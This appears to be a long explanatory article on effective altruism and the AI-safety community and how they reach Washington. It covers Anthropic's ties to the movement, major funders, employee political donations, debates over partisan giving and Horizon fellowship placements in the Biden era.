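# Effective altruism, the AI-safety community and the two US parties

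## What are effective altruism and the AI-safety community, and how do they reach Washington?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose followers use evidence and reason to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors paid for much of the early work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and people close to the movement took posts in the federal government during Joe Biden's presidency. Donald Trump's administration attacked the movement by name in September 2026, two months before Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

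Effective altruism has no leader. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the closest thing it has to a central body, supports the movement but does not direct it. The Centre describes effective altruism as a philosophy that encourages people to "combine compassion and care with evidence and reason". *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this definition in fairness before criticising the movement.

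Effective altruism's underlying argument comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he argued that if it is right to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance should make no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to start GiveWell, which helps donors choose charities by estimating how much good they do. Older raters had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. The movement's three main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which also traces this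 history.

Effective altruists often compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how much extra money or work would reduce it, and how little others already spend on it. This is why the same movement pays for malaria nets, shrimp welfare and AI research. AI now gets the most attention. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges this in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but says global health and development has received much more money for many years. Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so while the movement is under attack. But in July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder close to the movement, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, which fits his account.

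### From longtermism to AI

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. It starts from the premise that people not yet born count as much as people alive now. There could be trillions of them, and human extinction would prevent them from ever living. So even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large benefit today. In a hypothetical case where a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶), which few health charities could match.

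The link between that argument and AI came largely from rationalism, a neighbouring movement that grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Rationalism and effective altruism share many members. Once longtermists accepted that AI was among the likelier causes of extinction, and that few people were working on the risk, their own method led them to direct money and graduates to that work.

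An Economist leader, which Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, attacked the arithmetic behind longtermism. It argued that nobody can weigh quantities that stretch so far ahead and depend on so many unknowns, and that in a crude sum even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. This is a serious problem for longtermism but much less of one for AI safety, because the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Someone who puts the chance of a fatal AI catastrophe in their own lifetime at a few percent has reason enough to worry about the eight billion people now living. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", meaning the lives of people alive today. The dispute that matters for policy is therefore about how likely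 a catastrophe is. On that question, The Economist credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress.

### Effective altruists, the AI-safety community and Anthropic

Political attacks tend to merge three groups that overlap without being the same.

Effective altruists are people who call themselves that or who organise their giving and careers around the ideas of effective altruism. Many work on malaria or farm animals and have nothing to do with AI.

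The AI-safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them came through EA, but others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, came to warn of catastrophe from within their own field. Members of the community also disagree about what to do. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

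Anthropic makes the Claude models, employs about 5,300 people and listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. All seven of its founders worked at OpenAI before starting the firm in 2021. They say they left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's 2023 profile *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They agreed to hand control of the company's board to an outside group of experts with a limited financial interest in its success. In 2025 that group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, included Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell.

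Anthropic's leaders have many personal ties to EA. Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy. He later led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety commitment. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

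Both Amodeis nonetheless say they are not effective altruists. Dario says he is not part of the movement. Daniela told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and called the term a bit outdated. On another occasion she compared herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology without belonging to a party. It may be accurate to say they are not members, since EA has no membership, but the pledge and the marriage make it hard to believe they are distant from the movement. Some effective altruists have themselves complained that the company's leaders play down the connection.

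Visible ties to effective altruism are less common below Anthropic's leadership. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had taken the 10% pledge, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish business report. That is equivalent to about 1% of the company's workforce of 5,300. Pledges and conference registrations surely miss many sympathisers, and Transformer suspects there may be hundreds of pledgers, but neither count suggests that effective altruists make up most of the company.

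### The funders

Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder. It began as Open Philanthropy, which gave away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and took its present name in November 2025 as it sought other donors. It was funding AI-safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion across global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community itself. A comparison in Transformer earlier in 2026 implies about half that, so the two outlets probably count different things. In October 2025 the grantmaker admitted that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. It is also the primary funder of Transformer, which covers it and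 discloses the funding.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became rich through Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several recommenders to judge applications separately and combines their judgments into a proposed split of the money. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The institute makes grants too, but the public knows it better for its campaigning. In March 2023 it organised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Much of its money came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum.

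Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried were early investors in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency founder and EA donor, is serving 25 years for fraud. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, and a spokesperson said this was to avoid profiting personally.

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon outspend all of these funders. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the public offering price, although the shares fell below that price within days. The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Some of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one founder would donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children.

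Some of this money, though, will probably reach the organisations that check Anthropic's safety claims. Karnofsky has written that the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to its potential outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, and several other groups have published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff. One commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, warned that it would be easy to portray such groups as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". That is a weakness in Washington, where a congressional aide may have ten minutes to decide whose briefing to trust.

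### Four channels into Washington

Money and people from effective altruism and the AI-safety community reach policymaking in Washington through staffing, research and advice, lobbying, and elections. US tax and election law treats each of these activities differently, so one donor may fund several legally separate organizations.

Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code do most of the research, advice and training. Donors can deduct their gifts, but the charities may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying, meaning attempts to influence specific legislation, may form only a limited part of their work. Publishing a balanced study of AI risk or explaining a technical point to officials usually doesn't count as lobbying. Paying the salary of a fellow in a government office usually doesn't either, so these charities can also fund government staffing.

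Groups that want to lobby without limit use section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organisations. They may also back candidates, provided that elections are not their primary activity. Donations are not tax-deductible, but the group generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Many organisations run both a charity and a 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a charity, and its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lobbies. Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, is a 501(c)(4) that backs candidates who favour AI-safety regulation.

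A super PAC exists to influence elections. It may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from companies, but it may not give to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the filing may name only that group, not the people who fund it.

Unlike money given to a super PAC, direct donations to a campaign, or hard money, are capped by law and controlled by the candidate. In the 2025–26 cycle an individual could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies may not donate to federal candidates, but their employees may. By March 2026 Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four Democrats, including the New York assemblymember Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's count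 of federal filings. Under these limits a movement needs many donors to match what one rich person can give to a super PAC.

### Who works in an administration

A president fills roughly 4,000 posts with political appointees, from cabinet secretaries to junior aides. About 1,300 of these posts need Senate confirmation. Appointees can set priorities and draft executive orders, and they normally leave with the president who chose them.

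Career civil servants fill nearly all the rest. Agencies hire them for their qualifications, and they usually stay when the president changes and carry out the policies the new appointees set. New recruits are easier to dismiss than longer-serving staff because most serve a probationary period, often a year, during which the agency has to follow few procedures to remove them.

Some people who work in government offices are paid by outside institutions. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and certain nonprofits, for two years at a time and usually four at most, and the home institution may cover the salary. Congressional offices also take fellows paid by charities, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists. A fellow costs the office little or nothing and can bring knowledge it lacks. But the host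 can easily end the arrangement, and a fellow has influence only as long as someone with authority wants their advice.

Congress hires its staff separately from the White House. Members choose their personal aides, and the majority party controls most committee jobs, so an election can clear out congressional offices while leaving White House staff in place. That will happen on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) projected that Democrats would win between 251 and 268 House seats. Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called* reported that the Associated Press had called 254 seats for them by November 7, with 19 races open. In the Senate, Democrats and their independent allies had 54 seats, with two races open. Trump keeps the veto and the power to choose appointees,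 but a Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm them.

| Period | White House | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 – January 2023 | Biden (Democrat), from January 20, 2021 | Democratic | Democratic from January 20, 2021 (50–50, with the vice-president's casting vote) |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | Biden (Democrat) | Republican | Democratic |
| January 2025 – January 2027 | Trump (Republican), from January 20, 2025 | Republican | Republican |
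| From January 3, 2027 | Trump (Republican) | Democratic | Democratic |

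## How do effective altruists vote and give, and should the movement take sides?

Effective altruists are politically much closer to the incoming Democratic Congress than to the Republican White House. In the latest EA Survey, from 2024, about 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre left, 11.9% in the centre, and 4.5% on the right or centre right. Another 7.3% called themselves libertarians.

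Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, runs a survey of effective altruists that had 2,078 respondents in 2024. Respondents pick one political label from a list that runs from left to right and also includes "libertarian" and "other". The survey records political identity rather than votes, so how effective altruists vote has to be inferred. Most respondents live outside the United States, but the Americans lean further left. In figures that appear to come from the 2022 survey, 77% of US respondents leaned left and 2.1% leaned right.

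American adults as a whole lean slightly to the right. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a poll of 3,288 adult citizens in November and December 2024, used a similar set of labels. About 26% chose a label on the left, 24% chose the centre and 34% chose a label on the right.

Nobody knows how well the EA Survey represents the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that many people don't respond, the population is hard to find and keeps changing, and there is no complete list of effective altruists to check the sample against. People who are only loosely involved probably respond less often. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the movement is very unlikely to be politically balanced. In 2024, left-leaning respondents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than 15 to one. If right-leaning people were only a quarter as likely to respond, the true ratio would still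 be about four to one.

Changes from one survey to the next are harder to interpret. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* reported that 76.6% of respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. Two years later, the left's share had fallen by more than six points and the number of respondents by two-fifths, from 3,567. One reader suggested that leftists had quit the movement after its scandals. The survey team checked this by tracking people who gave the same email address both times. Of those who had chosen "left" in 2022, 77% did not reappear, compared with 73% of the centre left and 74% of the centre. Among the 228 people on the left who returned, 27% now called themselves centre left. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from people who stayed and changed their label.

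### Why are there so few conservatives?

Youth explains little of effective altruists' leftward lean. The average effective altruist surveyed in 2024 was 32, and young Americans lean only modestly further left than their elders. In YouGov's poll, 28% of people aged 18 to 29 chose a label on the left and 21% chose one on the right. Education doesn't explain much more. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, about 36% call themselves liberal and 27% conservative. Elite universities may be further left, but only about 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

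Living in America's coastal cities is also a weak explanation for effective altruists' left-wing views. In every country with many respondents, at least about 35% chose plain "left" in 2022, and in France that label was more popular than "centre left". The word means different things in different countries, and one commenter argued that for educated city-dwellers it mainly signals which group they belong to. In the commenter's view, most effective altruists are technocratic liberals who in another era might have fitted into the moderate wing of either American party.

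Religion probably matters more. In 2022 nearly 80% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and Americans without a religion lean clearly towards Democrats. Many religious conservatives already give through a church, so a secular movement that tells them where to donate has less to offer them. But Sleegers and Moss reported religion and politics separately, so their results don't show how much of the political lean is due to religion.

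The movement's causes might also put conservatives off. Foreign aid and animal welfare attract more support on the American left, and a philosophy that gives strangers abroad the same weight as neighbours conflicts with putting family and nation first. Yet effective altruists don't simply share progressives' priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which draws on the 2024 survey, just over a third of respondents rated climate change near the top, while about as many thought it should get little or no funding. The explanation fits AI risk least well, because an AI catastrophe would kill conservatives' families along with everyone else's, and distrust of big technology companies is common on the right.

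The remaining explanation is recruitment. In the discussion of the 2022 results, the survey team noted that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, but this gap is again much smaller than the one inside the movement. The rest of the imbalance may be partly self-sustaining, because people tend to avoid groups where almost nobody shares their views. A commenter who described himself as centre-right and libertarian complained that effective altruists treat a shortage of women or non-white members as a problem to fix, but make excuses for the shortage of conservatives. He has a point, particularly about the part of the movement that wants to influence a government conservatives often run.

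### What donation records show

Political donations are better evidence of partisan commitment than a label on a form, because they cost money. The movement's opponents can also cite them. Wynton Hall of the conservative outlet Breitbart, for example, has claimed that 99 percent of donations from Anthropic and its investors go to Democrats. Many employees of AI companies are not effective altruists, but some of the largest donors among them have close ties to the movement.

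The most detailed count of the early donations is in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor had given over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum, and the three biggest donors had given more than $285,000 between them. Transformer doesn't break the donations down by party, but the two largest recipients, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, are Democrats who wrote state AI laws. Together they received about a third of the Anthropic money.

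A breakdown of donations by party is available for the next three months, April to June 2026. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing*, a Daily Caller News Foundation report, sorted federal filings from that period by employer. Both outlets are conservative and had no reason to flatter Anthropic.

| Employees of | Total given | To Democrats | To Republicans |
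|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1,616,000 | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Google | over $608,000 | 72.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | about $296,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | $245,000 | more than 65% | 22% |
| xAI | $1,641 | 63% | 37% |

The shares for the first two companies and Meta don't add up to 100%, presumably because some money went to committees that belong to neither party. Excluding that money, 84% of what Anthropic's employees gave went to Democrats. This includes $500,000 that one researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave to DreamNYC, a super PAC that backed Bores. Without his gift, the Democratic share would be about 75%.

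So Hall's figure is wrong for Anthropic's employees, although they strongly favour Democrats. They are fairly typical of their industry. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that 15% of donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in an earlier midterm cycle, apparently 2022. The Republican share of donations from Anthropic's staff was close to that in the spring of 2026, and they gave Republicans about 19 times as much money as Google's staff did.

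Hall's argument would be stronger if he counted only direct gifts to candidates who have made AI an issue. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a running tally of employees' gifts to AI-related recipients, lists seven campaigns, all Democratic, that together received about $780,000. But the full tally is $5.29 million, of which $3.15 million went to Public First, which has both a Republican and a Democratic super PAC. Jan Leike, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, gave $400,000 to Public First itself and $100,000 to each of the two super PACs. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. His earlier giving was more partisan and much smaller. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* mentions $5,000 to a Biden fundraising committee in 2020, when he still worked at OpenAI.

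Anthropic's employees also have a political action committee designed to give to both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported its creation in April. Each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year, and 55% of the committee's contributions in its first quarter went to Republicans. The sums are small, though, with $198,250 given to candidates by December 1, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026).

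Anthropic's own money also goes mostly to a group that works with both parties, Public First Action, to which it had given $40 million by late 2026. The clearest exception came days before the midterms, when the company gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts. Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026) relays the breakdown from the New York Post: $525,000 for the state party, $150,000 for a statewide turnout group and $45,000 for each of five county organisations. A party spokeswoman said the money would help defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported, so the donation is hard to present in Washington as neutral, even though a San Francisco company has ordinary business reasons to please the party that runs California.

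### Investors and company leaders

The other half of Hall's claim concerns Anthropic's investors. The $174 million in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm’s federal AI vendor list* is more than 30 times what employees gave to AI-related recipients, so most of it must come from investors. But the total covers only donations to Democrats, so it doesn't show what share of investors' donations went to the party, and a few very rich people could account for most of it.

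In September 2016 Moskovitz, the AI-safety community's main funder, and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats defeat Trump. In the 2020 cycle he gave more than $20 million to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Biden, and he was again one of its large donors in 2024. The 2016 pledge and the 2020 donations came before Anthropic existed, so they are strong evidence of his politics but little evidence about the company he later invested in.

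Public records can also miss donations to Republicans. Bankman-Fried, another early investor, was a prominent Democratic donor in 2022. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that year, he said he had given about as much to Republicans but had kept it hidden. His fraud conviction makes his claim hard to trust, but nonprofits that don't name their donors make this kind of giving easy. The 99% figure is unreliable because the filings behind it leave out such donations.

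A single figure for a company's political giving can be misleading. OpenAI employees gave nothing to Republicans in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025. Brockman also funded a committee that opposed Bores. Two OpenAI employees gave a combined $205,000 to a group on the other side, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and 16 gave directly to Bores's campaign.

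Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, has switched from giving to Democrats to giving to Republicans. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found three federal donations by Brown before 2026, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders, $250 to a candidate in Virginia and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn, a candidate in Oregon with wealthy effective-altruist backers. In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving the maximum to Republicans. Brown has since begun donating to Republicans too, and he handles much of the company's contact with the White House. Shultz calls this a "conveniently timed rebrand", and the dates support that description. Trump said in October that he now liked Amodei, but nobody outside the White House can tell how much the donations influenced him.

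### The case for giving to Democrats

The movement's charities have to stay out of elections, so the debate is about what individuals and advocacy groups should do. Effective altruists who favour partisan giving use the movement's usual questions about scale, neglect and the difference extra money makes. On scale, they argue that Trump threatens American democracy, citing his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, his pardons for the January 6 rioters, his dismissal of traditionally independent officials and his hints at a third term. In late 2025, people forecasting on Metaculus put the chance that the US would no longer be a democracy by 2030 at about 10%, although few had contributed to that forecast. Supporters of partisan giving also point to the closure of USAID, the foreign-aid agency, and to an estimate that American aid had been saving 3.3 million lives a year. They add that if AI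 becomes vastly more capable before 2029, Trump's appointees will write the first rules for it.

American elections hardly look neglected. Kamala Harris's campaign raised more than $1 billion in 2024 and lost. Supporters of partisan giving answer that ordinary donors can still make a difference because the law limits how much anyone can give directly to a campaign. In late 2025 one supporter calculated that giving the legal maximum to every candidate on a list of recommendations would cost $64,000, which was also the most Moskovitz could have given those campaigns. Campaigns also pay less for advertising than outside groups do, and they can spend donations on staff, which a super PAC cannot do for them. This is a good argument for giving early to a little-known candidate with an unusual record on AI, but a much weaker one for giving to a well-funded Democrat in a national contest.

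Some effective altruists reject the claim that Trump threatens democracy. Early in 2025, one argued that Trump would not openly defy a court or interfere with elections, and that a president is entitled to dismiss executive branch employees. A minority of effective altruists had preferred Trump to Harris. The 2026 midterms went ahead and Trump's party lost both chambers, which counts against the fear that fair elections would soon end. But the administration also tried to set aside ballots in California over disputed claims about noncitizen voters, and failed because a state judge and a federal appeals court ruled against it. Someone who worried about democracy in 2025 could reasonably still be worried now.

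### The case against visible partisanship

Opponents of partisan giving, most of whom don't defend Trump, worry that if the movement funds one party, the other will stop listening to it, when AI policy has to survive governments of both. Nearly all the candidates who have put AI safety at the centre of their campaigns have been Democrats, so donors who pick the best candidates on the issue end up funding one party. If enough donors do this, Republicans may come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause and oppose it for that reason alone.

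Political donations can also hurt a donor's career. Federal records list donors by name and employer once their gifts to a campaign pass $200, so anyone who vets job applicants can look them up. This matters to a movement in which 12.8% of the most engaged survey respondents gave government and policy as their main career strategy. Supporters of partisan giving acknowledge this risk. The same list of recommended candidates came with advice that people willing to serve as political appointees under Trump should not give to Democrats, or even to Republicans who oppose him. People seeking civil-service jobs were still advised to think carefully before donating, even though the law forbids political discrimination in those jobs.

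Others doubt that effective altruists would be good at politics. They are mostly young, highly educated and trained in technical subjects, and they don't know many of the voters who moved towards Trump in 2024. In California they failed to get SB 1047, an AI-safety bill, past a Democratic governor, which should have been easier than swinging a presidential election. These are fair reasons for effective altruists not to run campaigns themselves, but weaker reasons not to fund people who already know how.

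Caution has not protected the movement much either. By September 2026 Public First had a Republican super PAC and Anthropic's employee committee had given most of its money to Republicans, but the administration still attacked effective altruism by name. Those who favour open partisanship can argue that the movement already suffers from being seen as Democratic, so it may as well back the candidates it wants. Their opponents can answer that donation records helped to create that image. Hall's figure of 99% was wrong, but the true figure for Anthropic's employees, 84% in the spring of 2026, would have supported his point almost as well.

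For individuals, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. An engineer who will never want a federal job loses little by giving $7,000 to Wiener, while a policy researcher who hopes to advise a Republican senator may lose a lot. But journalists and political opponents add up donations by employer and by movement, so the engineer's gift also affects how Republicans see the researcher, who may have given nothing and may need their trust.

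## How did people from this community enter the federal government under Biden?

People close to effective altruism entered Joe Biden's government mainly through think tanks and a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy funded. A few held senior White House posts. More were fellows on placements of a year or two, though two-thirds of the first cohort of fellows worked at think tanks and other nonprofits rather than in government.

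Effective altruists publicly discussed their reasons for entering government. In June 2017 Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, told effective altruists at Harvard that government jobs held a lot of "low-hanging fruit" that "we should be picking as effective altruists" (Matheny 2017).

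He argued that even fairly junior staff at the White House budget office and on the congressional appropriations committees influence decisions worth billions of dollars, and that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. This estimate is too high, because an official who affects a decision rarely redirects all the money. A 10% chance of redirecting 1% of that money would be worth $10 million, minus whatever the next-best candidate would have achieved in the same job. But $10 million is still a lot compared with a junior salary, so the argument mostly holds.

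Matheny recommended stints of two or five years rather than lifelong careers, with moves between government, industry, universities and nonprofits. He also suggested finding people whose jobs looked useful and copying the important steps in their biographies. He said government was "nowhere near the saturation point" for effective altruists, and he invited anyone interested in national security or catastrophic risk to contact him. The plan didn't depend on the Democrats, and Matheny was serving in the first Trump administration when he gave the talk.

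### Matheny's path to the White House

Matheny started in global health, working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In 2002 scientists built a polio virus from scratch, and he began to worry that somebody would recreate smallpox or make something worse. He moved into defences against engineered diseases and then to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on existential risk, according to the biography with his 2016 talk, *Government-driven science and technology*. He said he joined IARPA because other people were better researchers and he could get them money. One IARPA programme had more than $50 million to develop ways of checking whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine makes it.

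In 2019 he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its launch and another $42 million in 2021, almost all of its funding, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). CSET said it had complete control over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI already causes.

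Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and oversaw policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy until June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan to help write the administration's AI policy. Buchanan ran the work on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had built up. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on government records released under freedom-of-information law, shows that Matheny borrowed Buchanan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The university kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, covered his pay while he worked at the White House.

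The records contain much less evidence about whose interests Buchanan served. Semafor, a news site, called him one of the main architects of Biden's limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the Washington Examiner noted that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. But Anthropic did so in a 2025 letter, more than two years after the first controls, and many people in both parties wanted to slow China's military use of AI for reasons unrelated to the company. Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules, that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

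Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny had discretion over how to spend both grants.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the think tank, found while recruiting staff in 2019 that people who understood AI often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he knew of few programmes that could train them. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate one. The first fellows started in 2022 under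 Open Philanthropy's name, and Horizon then took over the programme as a separate organisation.

Applicants send in a CV and short essays, and the programme's staff choose among them with help from outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the 2023 cohort, most of those selected trained part-time for ten weeks, learning how agencies and Congress work and how to write for officials. Those going to Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks.

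They then had to find a host, which could be a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The programme introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but each host decided whether to accept them. Anyone who didn't find a host in time, usually within two months, had to leave. In the first year all 15 finalists found one. Placements lasted six months or a year. Fellows could renew them for up to two years in total, or move from a think tank to a government office for the second year.

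In 2023 the programme paid most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, plus money for health insurance. Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The rates have since risen to $130,000 and $78,000, and a new class of senior fellows receives at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

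Fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. But congressional fellows may brief members, prepare hearings, build coalitions and draft legislation, and fellows in agencies may write policy documents and coordinate with other departments. A fellow could therefore help write a law on a subject that mattered a great deal to the donor funding their salary, even if the donor never instructed them.

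### Did the programme select for the movement's views?

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico in 2023 that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. That is hard to reconcile with the first call for applicants, which Open Philanthropy posted on the EA Forum in 2021. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among three selection criteria, ahead of fitness for policy work and technical experience. It also said the programme was meant to bring more people into the parts of US policy that mattered to Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work".

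Later documents used softer wording. The call for the 2023 cohort asked for people with interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, which would include many people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. A Google document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it also valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon had removed that language from its page about the fellowship.

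The denials may well have been true of Horizon when its staff made them, but they were misleading about the programme's history, because its organisers had publicly said they would select the first cohort partly for agreement with longtermism. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing even those fellows, and Zwetsloot agreed that he had run the project independently. The foundation therefore did not choose the fellows, but the organisers' stated criteria still favoured its outlook.

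However, some Horizon fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an article largely hostile to the institute.

### Where the fellows went

Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow. The total includes grants to some hosts and the cost of running the programme. The grant page lists all 15 fellows and their hosts.

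| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings Institution (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSET, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Center for Democracy and Technology, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Executive branch | 3 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Defense Department, Department of Health and Human Services |
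| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich, a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

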